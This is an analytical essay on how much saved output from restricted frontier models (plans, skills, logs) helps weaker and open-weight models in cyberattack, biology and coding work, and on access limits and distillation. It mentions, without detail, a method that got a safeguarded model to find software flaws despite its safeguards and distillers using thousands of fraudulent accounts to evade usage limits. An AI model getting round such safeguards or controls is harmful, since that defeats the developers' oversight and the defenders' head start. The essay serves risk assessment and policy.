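Training has not always brought an open-weight model up to the frontier. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see how dangerous its release could be. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. But both models date from 2025, and newer open-weight models are much more capable to begin with.

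### Finding flaws in software

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, tested how much of this work smaller models could do. He extracted the relevant part of code in which Mythos had found flaws and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight detected a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. Only one identified the full problem behind a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, and one labelled that code sound. Fort concludes that a company's advantage in this field comes much more from the system around the model than from the model itself.

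Critics replied that choosing which code to examine was the hard part. In the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter contrasts searching a million lines for a flaw with looking at three lines that contain one. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the small models had hints about what to look for. Fort concedes both points and says the results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

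A follow-up test strengthens the critics' case. Fort showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. False alarms do little harm when somebody has already picked the right piece of code, but they can make a wide search useless. Suppose the programmer's accounting software has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that flags all ten and two thirds of the sound ones would give her about 6,670 warnings to check. The rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, because the repaired function closely resembles the flawed one, but even a 5% rate would give her about 500 false alarms along with the ten real flaws.

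Fort answers that a good scaffold narrows the search before a small model sees any code. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort points to AISLE's discoveries in heavily tested programs, and the company counts more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. These discoveries are good evidence that the scaffold matters, but they don't show that small models are enough, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

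Reports of new flaws also rose after Mythos appeared, although small models had been available for much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that rise probably came from extra effort, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for finding flaws. On balance, the critics seem right that finding the target is the harder part, at least for small models without an expert's scaffold.

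A weaker model can therefore make almost full use of a flaw's location, because the location fits on one line and the model can often see the problem once it knows where to look. But this helps with only that flaw, and finding the next one requires the frontier model again or a scaffold as good as the one Fort describes.

An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried most about Mythos's ability to do this from start to finish. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026), two larger public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced the main building blocks, but making them work reliably remained difficult.

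### Attacking a whole network

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, measures whether they can carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

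Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's newest network, has stronger defences and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
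|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Still, Sol is a capable model and was one of the strong partners in the handover experiments.

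Long execution probably explains part of the difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra. The two scored close together on most short, well-defined challenges, at 94% and 100% in one case. On scenarios that require a whole attack, Sol averaged 27% and Astra 59%. Small differences in reliability compound over a long job. A model that succeeds at 94% of steps completes ten in a row 54% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% does so 90% of the time.

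But difficulty completing long attacks can't be the whole explanation, because Sol also seems to have trouble finding targets. Irregular also set challenges in which the models had to find unknown flaws in real systems, and on the easiest of these Astra succeeded 63% of the time and Sol 14%.

In the institute's test each model worked alone, so the results don't show whether Sol could have broken into Zero Energy with a plan written by Astra. A fair test would also give Sol a plan it had written itself, as a control. If Astra wrote its plan after a successful run, the plan would contain the route into the network, and Sol's results on short challenges suggest that it could follow much of it. The plan would then be transferring information, like the line that gives a weaker model the location of the rounding fault.

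Testing Sol on a second network that Astra had never entered would show whether Sol had also learned a method. The benefit would probably be smaller there. Constantin reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools during the attack. A plan written beforehand can recommend experiments but can't include their results.

Many real attacks don't need a frontier model's plan. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre thinks attackers have become faster and cheaper mainly because they can combine existing attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They evidently already have scaffolds and models good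 enough to attack organisations that neglect basic security, so a frontier model's plan would add little there. It could matter much more against a network as well defended as Zero Energy.

### Work done by hand

In laboratory biology, someone has to carry out the plan by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and mid-2025 frontier models without safety classifiers. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the steps themselves. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

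Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The clearest benefit was on one task, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

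Some results suggest that execution was a large obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including every AI model, perhaps because beginners needed to see the work done. On the only task where the researchers could check this, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed. But the models gave many wrong answers on another task, so some participants also lacked a correct plan. A trial could separate these obstacles by giving another group correct instructions at the start.

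Results were very different for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on written and coding tasks in biology from about 5% to over 17%. The comparison with the laboratory trial is rough because the people and tasks were different. Still, the difference in results fits the idea that AI passes on knowledge more easily than manual skill, and is a reason not to treat a high score on a written biology test as a measure of what someone could do in a laboratory.

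The laboratory trial also gave participants more help than a saved plan would. They could go back to the models whenever something went wrong, and 60% of the AI group uploaded images for the models to examine. A weaker model could give a novice with a saved plan some of that help.

All of this applies less to trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and can recognise a wrong answer. For them, planning may be a larger share of the difficulty. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, so its numbers are a poor guide to the help a novice could get now.

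### How far the coding and web results carry over

Coding and web experiments are most informative about dangerous tasks that are also fairly short, done on a computer, and quick to show the model whether a step succeeded. Even for these tasks, the estimate that a plan closes about a third of the gap doesn't carry over directly, because each task in SWE-bench Verified starts with a description of a known fault, which someone searching for an unknown flaw doesn't have. A plan that identifies a flaw the frontier model has already found might close more than a third of the gap for that flaw but almost none of it for the next one.

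Failure also has few consequences in these experiments. Zambrano and colleagues counted a web task as solved if an agent managed it once in five runs, but an intruder whose first attempt sets off an alarm may not get a second. The Zero Energy results don't cover this case because no defenders were there to respond. A weaker model makes more mistakes while following the same plan, so active defenders would probably reduce the value of a saved plan more than they would reduce the frontier model's own success.

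Practice is also harder to transfer to laboratory work, because revising a skill and reinforcement learning both take many attempts that a program can score. Cybersecurity has simulated networks for this, but a single laboratory attempt can take days, and it's often unclear which step caused a failure. Results from software can help estimate how well a written plan conveys the steps of laboratory work, but not whether someone with the plan can carry them out.

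## How long the gain lasts

The experiments so far mostly test a plan, a skill or a trained model soon after it is made. If a programmer loses access to her frontier model in June and keeps working through the autumn, the value of the material she saved from it will by then depend on how quickly it stops fitting her work and how soon she can download an open-weight model that does as well without it.

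### Stock and flow

When the programmer loses access to the frontier model, she keeps the plans, skills and logs she has saved, and perhaps a retrained model. She no longer gets new plans, corrections or help with unexpected problems. In the COPE experiment on competition maths, the small model got most of the way to the large model's score with help that a user could have saved in advance, but it closed the rest of the gap only with new help from the large model.

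The flow also improves as developers release better models, while the stock doesn't change. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests them. Claude Fable 5, the model the programmer used in June, scored at least 323 but less than 337. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. A colleague who kept paying now gets plans from Claude Fable 5.2, while the programmer's folder still contains the work of Claude Fable 5.

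### What wears the stock down

A plan for one job is no longer useful once the job is done. Knowing where a security flaw is also becomes less valuable as users install the fix. A plan that hasn't been used becomes less useful too, as the program changes and the plan no longer describes it correctly.

Skills last longer, but they also depend on assumptions about the software around them. The survey *SoK* (2026) explains that a correct skill can fail without being edited when tools, data formats or the surrounding work change. Suppose the programmer's invoice-testing skill has the agent read tax rates from a certain file. In September, her company starts keeping the current rates elsewhere but leaves the old file in place. The agent still reads the old file, so the tests run without errors but accept invoices with outdated tax.

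*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) calls this silent staleness. An agent can repair a skill after a visible failure, but here it gets no error message. One remedy is to check the skill's assumptions. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, a monitor that identifies the assumption that no longer holds. The paper recommends that a person review the suggested repair before using it.

Many users don't update the skills they adopt. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of skills in real use, found that 53% received no updates after adoption. This is not a failure rate, because a skill may keep working for years without updates if nothing around it changes. Details of the local set-up were the most likely to change. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that most changes to maintained skills on GitHub refine or complete the text, while ways to verify a skill and recover from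 its failures remain underdeveloped.

A stock of skills also loses value when the kind of work changes. A skill for testing invoices doesn't help with payroll, and Belikova and colleagues found that a skill for one office role lowered performance in another. A retrained model copes better with new tasks. Lù and Reddy's student model improved even on a business platform it had never seen, though it closed much less of the gap on longer tasks. Thangarajah and colleagues came closest to testing how the gain ages. The coding model they trained did at least as well in a newer version of Claude Code, but one software update is little evidence of how it would perform after a year of them.

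### How soon open-weight models catch up

The saved plans, skills and traces can also become redundant while they still work. If a new open-weight model can test invoices as well as the June frontier model did, the programmer no longer gains anything from having had early access to that model.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to October 2025. The test is lenient, since the open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score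 to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

Other estimates cover particular abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cybersecurity tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates short tasks from attacks on whole simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates how far models lag in the length of task they can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, by contrast, reports an overall measure from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government.

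| What the test covers | Date in 2026 | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, average over five months | January–May | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | 3 months | Raschka |
| Length of task completed | September | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
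| Visual reasoning about furniture | September | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity, short tasks | July | 4 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, attacks on whole networks | July | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, combined index | October | 6–7 months | Barry |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see, across 17 benchmarks in total. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Developers can't see the programmer's accounting software either, so her wait may be longer than the headline figures.

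The lag also rises and falls with the timing of releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. For the programmer, the useful date is when an open model overtook Fable 5. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had done so by 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's launch and about four and a half months after her two weeks ended.

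In cybersecurity, the UK institute found that open models' lag behind closed ones had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides the first evidence, which is mixed. Kimi K3, released in July, completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before April. But it averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a separate test with 41 known flaws, it never achieved the most serious outcome, while the strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws.

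By September, another open model had come much closer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities of the kind Anthropic had restricted in Mythos Preview five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. The model may still have been a little behind, given Barry's figure of 6–7 months for it. Either way, a user who saved material from Mythos Preview in April would have had a much smaller advantage by the autumn.

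### An older frontier planner against a newer open model

An experiment from October 2026 suggests how much of a planning advantage a newer open model can replace. In *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026) gave models a photograph of a home or office and an instruction in Persian. The model acting as planner wrote the steps a robot should take, and a program scored them from 0 to 1 by how well their content and order matched a reference plan.

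With the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B as the planner, the average score over 95 tasks was 0.521. Replacing it with the newer Gemma 4 31B raised the score to 0.638, and using a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised it to 0.678. The newer open model therefore provided about three quarters of the closed model's gain over Gemma 3 (0.117 of 0.157). In one task, the robot had to pour jam into an upside-down bowl. Gemma 3 left out the step of turning the bowl over, while the other two models included it.

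Gemini 2.5 Pro, the closed planner in this comparison, is almost ten months older than Gemma 4 (June 2025 and April 2026, according to Epoch AI's data). Because it was no longer a current frontier model, the result is a poor guide to the value of today's frontier planners. It is a better match for the programmer's situation, since she is comparing what an old frontier model could do with what a new open one can. The match is still imperfect because Gemini wrote a new plan for every task, while the programmer has only saved files.

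The setting is also very narrow. No robot carried out the plans, and a sensible plan can score badly if it differs from the reference plan. The closed planner's extra gain was statistically significant on its own, but not after Pourasghari and colleagues corrected for the paper's 40 comparisons. The gain from the newer Gemma remained significant after the correction.

By the time of this experiment, none of the services available to the researchers still offered Gemma 3 27B. Even an open-weight model can disappear from hosting services, so a programmer who relies on one has reason to keep her own copy of the weights.

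### A rough calculation

A simple formula can combine these effects. It is an illustration, not a fitted model:

U(t) = G × r × c × 2^(−t/h) × (1 − t/L)

U(t) is the uplift, in percentage points, that a user retains t months after access to the frontier model ends. The comparison is with someone who has the latest open-weight model but never used the frontier one. G is the original gap between the two models, r is the share of that gap that the saved material recovers, and c is the share of the user's tasks that the material covers. The material loses half its usefulness every h months. L is the number of months until open-weight models match the old frontier model, after which the uplift is zero.

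| Input | Example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, G | 40 points | Measurable for any two models; 21 and 22 points in the handover experiment |
| Gap recovered, r | 50% | Measured, but varies: about a third for a coding plan, 11–36% for skills, 19–52% for web training |
| Tasks covered, c | 60% | A guess |
| Half-life, h | 6 months | A guess |
| Lag, L | 8 months | Measured, but varies: from about 2 to 10 months |

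With these values, the uplift starts at 40 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12 points. After four months, the material is 63% as useful as it was at the start and open-weight models have closed half the gap, so the uplift is 12 × 0.63 × 0.5, or about 3.8 points. It is 7.1 points after two months and 1.5 after six.

The uplift left after four months depends heavily on the lag. A lag of ten months would leave 4.5 points, and a lag of four months would leave nothing. The half-life matters less, since halving it to three months would leave 2.4 points and doubling it to a year would leave 4.8. If the programmer's lag was the four and a half months that Raschka's index implies for Fable 5, her uplift after four months was below one point, even with a generous estimate of 50% for the share of the gap recovered.

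In the example, open-weight models gain 40 points in eight months, or five points a month. At that rate, the initial 12-point uplift equals about two and a half months of ordinary progress, and the 3.8 points left after four months equal about three weeks.

The smooth curve is the least realistic part of the formula, because open-weight models improve in jumps. The programmer's advantage would stay about the same between releases and then fall in a single day. The formula also gives everything in the folder the same half-life, although a plan may be useless by the next morning and a retrained model may work for as long as she has a computer that runs it. L must also be measured from the end of her access. If the frontier model had already been out for three months when she lost it, open models would need three months less to catch up.

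### When old material gains value

The formula keeps r constant, but a user who switches to a better open-weight model may gain more from the same files. Tang and colleagues found that with spreadsheet skills written by Qwen-3.6-27B, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 18.4 points, the 9-billion-parameter model gained 26.2, and Qwen-3.6-27B itself gained 40.9.

This pattern did not hold outside the Qwen family. The same skills added 23.7 points for Gemma-4-31B and 12.9 for Gemini-3.5-Flash, which both started with higher scores than any Qwen model. Part of the 40.9 points may also come from a model following instructions in its own style. An old skill can also lower a better model's score, as happened when Gemini followed workarounds written for a much smaller model. The programmer should therefore test each new model with and without her skills before loading them by default.

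The logs may stay useful for longer than the model she trained on them. That model is a modified version of an open-weight model from June, and a new release could soon outperform it. She can then train the new model on the same logs, but this will help only if the June frontier model that produced them is better at something than the new model is.

Using old material more effectively rarely makes up for the closing gap. In the example, the uplift would still be 12 points after four months only if r rose from 50% to almost 160%, which means the new model with the old files would have to outperform the old frontier model by a wide margin. The programmer would probably get more done in October than in June, but mostly because of the new model, which everyone else can download too.

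A plan for one difficult job is an exception. Suppose the frontier model planned a complete rewrite of the accounting software, but no open-weight model available in June could carry it out. If a model released in September could do the job with the plan, and one released in November could do it without, the plan would be useless for three months and then allow the rewrite to happen two months earlier. The formula doesn't cover this case because it only allows the gain to fall over time.

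## What staged and time-limited access can hold back

Developers and the US government restricted several powerful models during 2026, mostly because the models could attack computer systems. People who lose access get no new help from a model but keep the plans, skills and logs they have already saved. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the restriction.

### The access programmes of 2026

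Under a programme that began on 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

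A week later, the vetted partners got Mythos 5 and everyone else got Fable 5, its safeguarded version. Anthropic describes Fable's performance as effectively the same as Mythos's in sessions that don't trigger the safeguards. The company also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to investigate misuse. The vetted group has since grown. In October, Anthropic opened a verification programme with three levels of access for security teams, and in *Claude Mythos 5.2* it invites life scientists to apply through a similar programme.

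On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from both models after Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter mentioned no change to the restrictions on Fable (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government trusted its users. Fable returned on 1 July.

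Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners instead of the public. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI explains that the government had asked for this and objects to making such a process the long-term default. Roughly 20 customers were approved, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary framework that let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before its release. Sol's preview lasted 13 days, until the public rollout began on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

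OpenAI also runs a programme for defenders. In May, those who proved their identity met fewer refusals when they reviewed code or checked repairs, and a smaller group could use a more permissive model (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). In August, OpenAI expanded the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and within days to paying customers, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's most advanced cybersecurity uses for a small group of testers.

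Open weights require a different approach, because a developer can't take them back. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes releasing a powerful model in stages. The developer could first offer monitored access through an API, then let users train the model on the developer's servers, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. The company had already published the weights of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, because it judged that they added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, so the staged path is mostly a plan for stronger models.

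### Which transfers would defeat these aims

| Aim | Example | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A head start for defenders | Project Glasswing, Daybreak | Leaked reports of unrepaired flaws, or a method that lets weaker models find them |
| Time to test | GPT-5.6 Sol preview | Useful material saved by many users before testing ends |
| Keeping out certain users | The order of 12 June, bans on distillers | An approved user passing on files or selling logs |
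| Keeping everyone away from certain topics | Fable's safeguards | General methods or training data that also help with those topics |

The saved material that most threatens defenders' head start is probably plain information, such as a list of unrepaired flaws. If that list leaked, an attacker could skip the search for flaws, which is the hardest part of the work for weaker models. The list could fit in an email. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after its June expansion, and every one that finds flaws faster than it repairs them has such a list.

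Anthropic recognises part of this problem. In June it called checking, disclosing and repairing flaws the bottleneck in cybersecurity, and said it would shift its support towards that work. The number of flaws partners find is therefore a poor measure of their head start. If a partner's report of an unrepaired flaw leaks, it could even make an attack easier.

Once the repair is installed, the attacker's copy of the report is useless against that system, and the defender keeps the repair without needing further access to the model. A repaired program may be the most durable thing a user can save from a frontier model.

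Restricting access to allow time for testing works much better before release than after it. If the government had found a serious problem in GPT-5.6 Sol during the preview, about 20 known customers would have held saved material. Fable had been public for three days when Anthropic switched it off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and nobody could have recovered what they had saved.

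In Fable's case, that probably did little harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot, identified the same flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. Amazon's method had also produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is right to compare the leaked output with what weaker models can already produce. The file that the programmer saved from Fable makes no difference if her open-weight model could have written the same one.

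Vetting controls who can build up a stock of a model's plans, skills and traces, but has much less effect on who ends up with them. An approved American user could send a skill written by Mythos to a colleague abroad as easily as any other document. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which keep intruders out of their accounts but don't protect finished plans saved on a laptop. Anthropic's partners have to meet its security requirements to get access, and it would make sense for those requirements to also cover how partners store outputs.

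People can also buy logs of other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this trade as harder to stop than direct attacks on a developer's service. The buyer needs no account, and the seller may have been an ordinary customer when the conversations took place.

Topic restrictions can stop Fable from writing a plan for an attack, but weaker models can still learn general methods from its outputs, such as how to read unfamiliar code, test a guess and recover from errors. The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues suggests that such harmless outputs can improve a model's ability on a restricted topic, but that experiment trained the model on them. Nobody has shown that giving a model a few general plans or skills, without training, has a comparable effect.

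In a staged open-weight release, saved outputs matter only while the developer might still withhold the weights. Once the weights are published, users have the model itself and no longer need to imitate it.

### Limits on volume

A developer can also limit how much each customer uses a model. Suppose the programmer's subscription had allowed 50 calls to the frontier model a day, or 700 over her two weeks. The table compares this invented allowance with the number of calls used to produce some results in earlier experiments. For the two training runs, it counts only the successful trajectories, so the true numbers of calls were higher.

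| What the user wants | Calls to the stronger model | Compared with 700 calls |
|---|---|---|
| A repair plan, with time to explore the program | About 25 | 4% |
| A skill revised through practice | 10–40 | 1–6% |
| Training for a web agent | About 16,000 | 23 times as many |
| Training for a coding agent | About 36,300 | 52 times as many |

The limit would hardly affect someone who wants a few good plans or skills. It would stop one person from collecting enough trajectories to train an agent in the same way, but a narrow ability may need far fewer examples. Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 selected examples in mathematics.

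Large distillers get around per-account limits by using many accounts. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a policy institute, cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 667 exchanges per account, less than the programmer's two-week allowance. Per-account limits work only if the developer can tell which accounts belong together.

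A provider has to watch patterns as well as volume. A paper on distillation by Chinese companies from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, groups the useful signals into the content of the prompts, the identity of the customer, the origin of the connection, and behaviour over time, such as identical templates appearing in many accounts. A sudden move to a new model is another sign. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A well-prepared distiller could presumably collect a great deal during a two-week offer.

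Each company may see only part of a distillation campaign, because someone can reach the same model through its developer, through cloud companies such as Amazon, and through services that route requests to many models. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. CNAS points out that this promise can prevent the developer from detecting distillation on Amazon's service. Sharing more data would help with detection but weaken a promise that honest customers rely on.

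None of these signals would pick out the programmer, because one person asking for a plan to repair an invoice program looks the same whether she intends to carry it out with the frontier model or an open-weight one.

### Government action against distillation

The US government has concentrated on distillation at industrial scale. On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. The next day, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate campaigns to do so. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that Beijing attached great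 importance to protecting intellectual property.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

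Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

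The officials are right that distillation is a standard technique. American developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar. The American complaint is about unauthorised access, including using false identities and evading limits on where a service may be used, which can break a contract even when the technique is standard.

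Public evidence can't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' abilities. CNAS, which favours strong action, explains that measuring this directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which might be easy to distil, but a company with limited resources would also choose to develop those abilities first.

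Nathan Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150–400 billion tokens. Divided equally among three companies, that is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model. CNAS, which cites the estimate, overstates the difference as "orders of magnitude" when it is roughly one. Each company's share would still be a lot of training data if the company used all of it.

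IAPS recommends penalising the companies because they presumably knew they were breaking the developers' terms. It suggests that the government consider adding them to the Entity List, which would require a licence to export American technology to them. A second option is a 2022 law on trade secret theft, which requires the president to impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions on a foreign offender. IAPS acknowledges that treating a model's combined outputs as a trade secret would be a new interpretation of the law. It also proposes common defensive standards for smaller providers and for services that resell access.

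Penalties of this kind can reduce future collection, but they can't remove what a student model has already learned. If the student's developer publishes its weights, other companies can distil from it without contacting an American service. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that depends on new teaching material would fall behind if the supply stopped, but its existing models would work as well as before.

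### Measures that take saved material into account

Developers and governments mostly test frontier models alone, but some users will combine them with other models. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of combining a model with other tools. Toh and Jain similarly argue that a safety evaluation of an open-weight model provides little evidence about the modified versions people make from it.

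A more realistic test would include the weaker models that users will still have after their access ends. Testers would use the frontier model with its public safeguards on, save the plans and skills it writes, and give them to the best open-weight model available. They would then set that model new tasks in a closed test environment, and compare its results with those it gets using plans and skills it wrote itself. Anthropic's work after the Amazon report comes close, since it checked whether weaker models could produce the same output as Fable, but it did not test whether Fable's output made those models better at anything else. The cost shouldn't be prohibitive, since even the hardest network test at Britain's AI Security Institute cost a few hundred dollars per run in model use.

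Risk assessments could also count the output that users will keep. After the events of June, Anthropic proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could find the method. The first criterion already takes weaker models into account. None of the four covers how long the output stays useful after the developer has blocked the method, which could be a day for output about a single flaw that is then repaired and many months for a general procedure.

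Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic would help with such an estimate. If the company discovers misuse soon after it happens, it can look up what the user received. But a skill can easily remain useful for longer than 30 days, so the user will often still have it after Anthropic has deleted its copy. Anthropic may also have no record of what some vetted users of Mythos 5.2, the least restricted model, saved. Eligible security customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data can keep that agreement for this model until a new monitoring system is ready.

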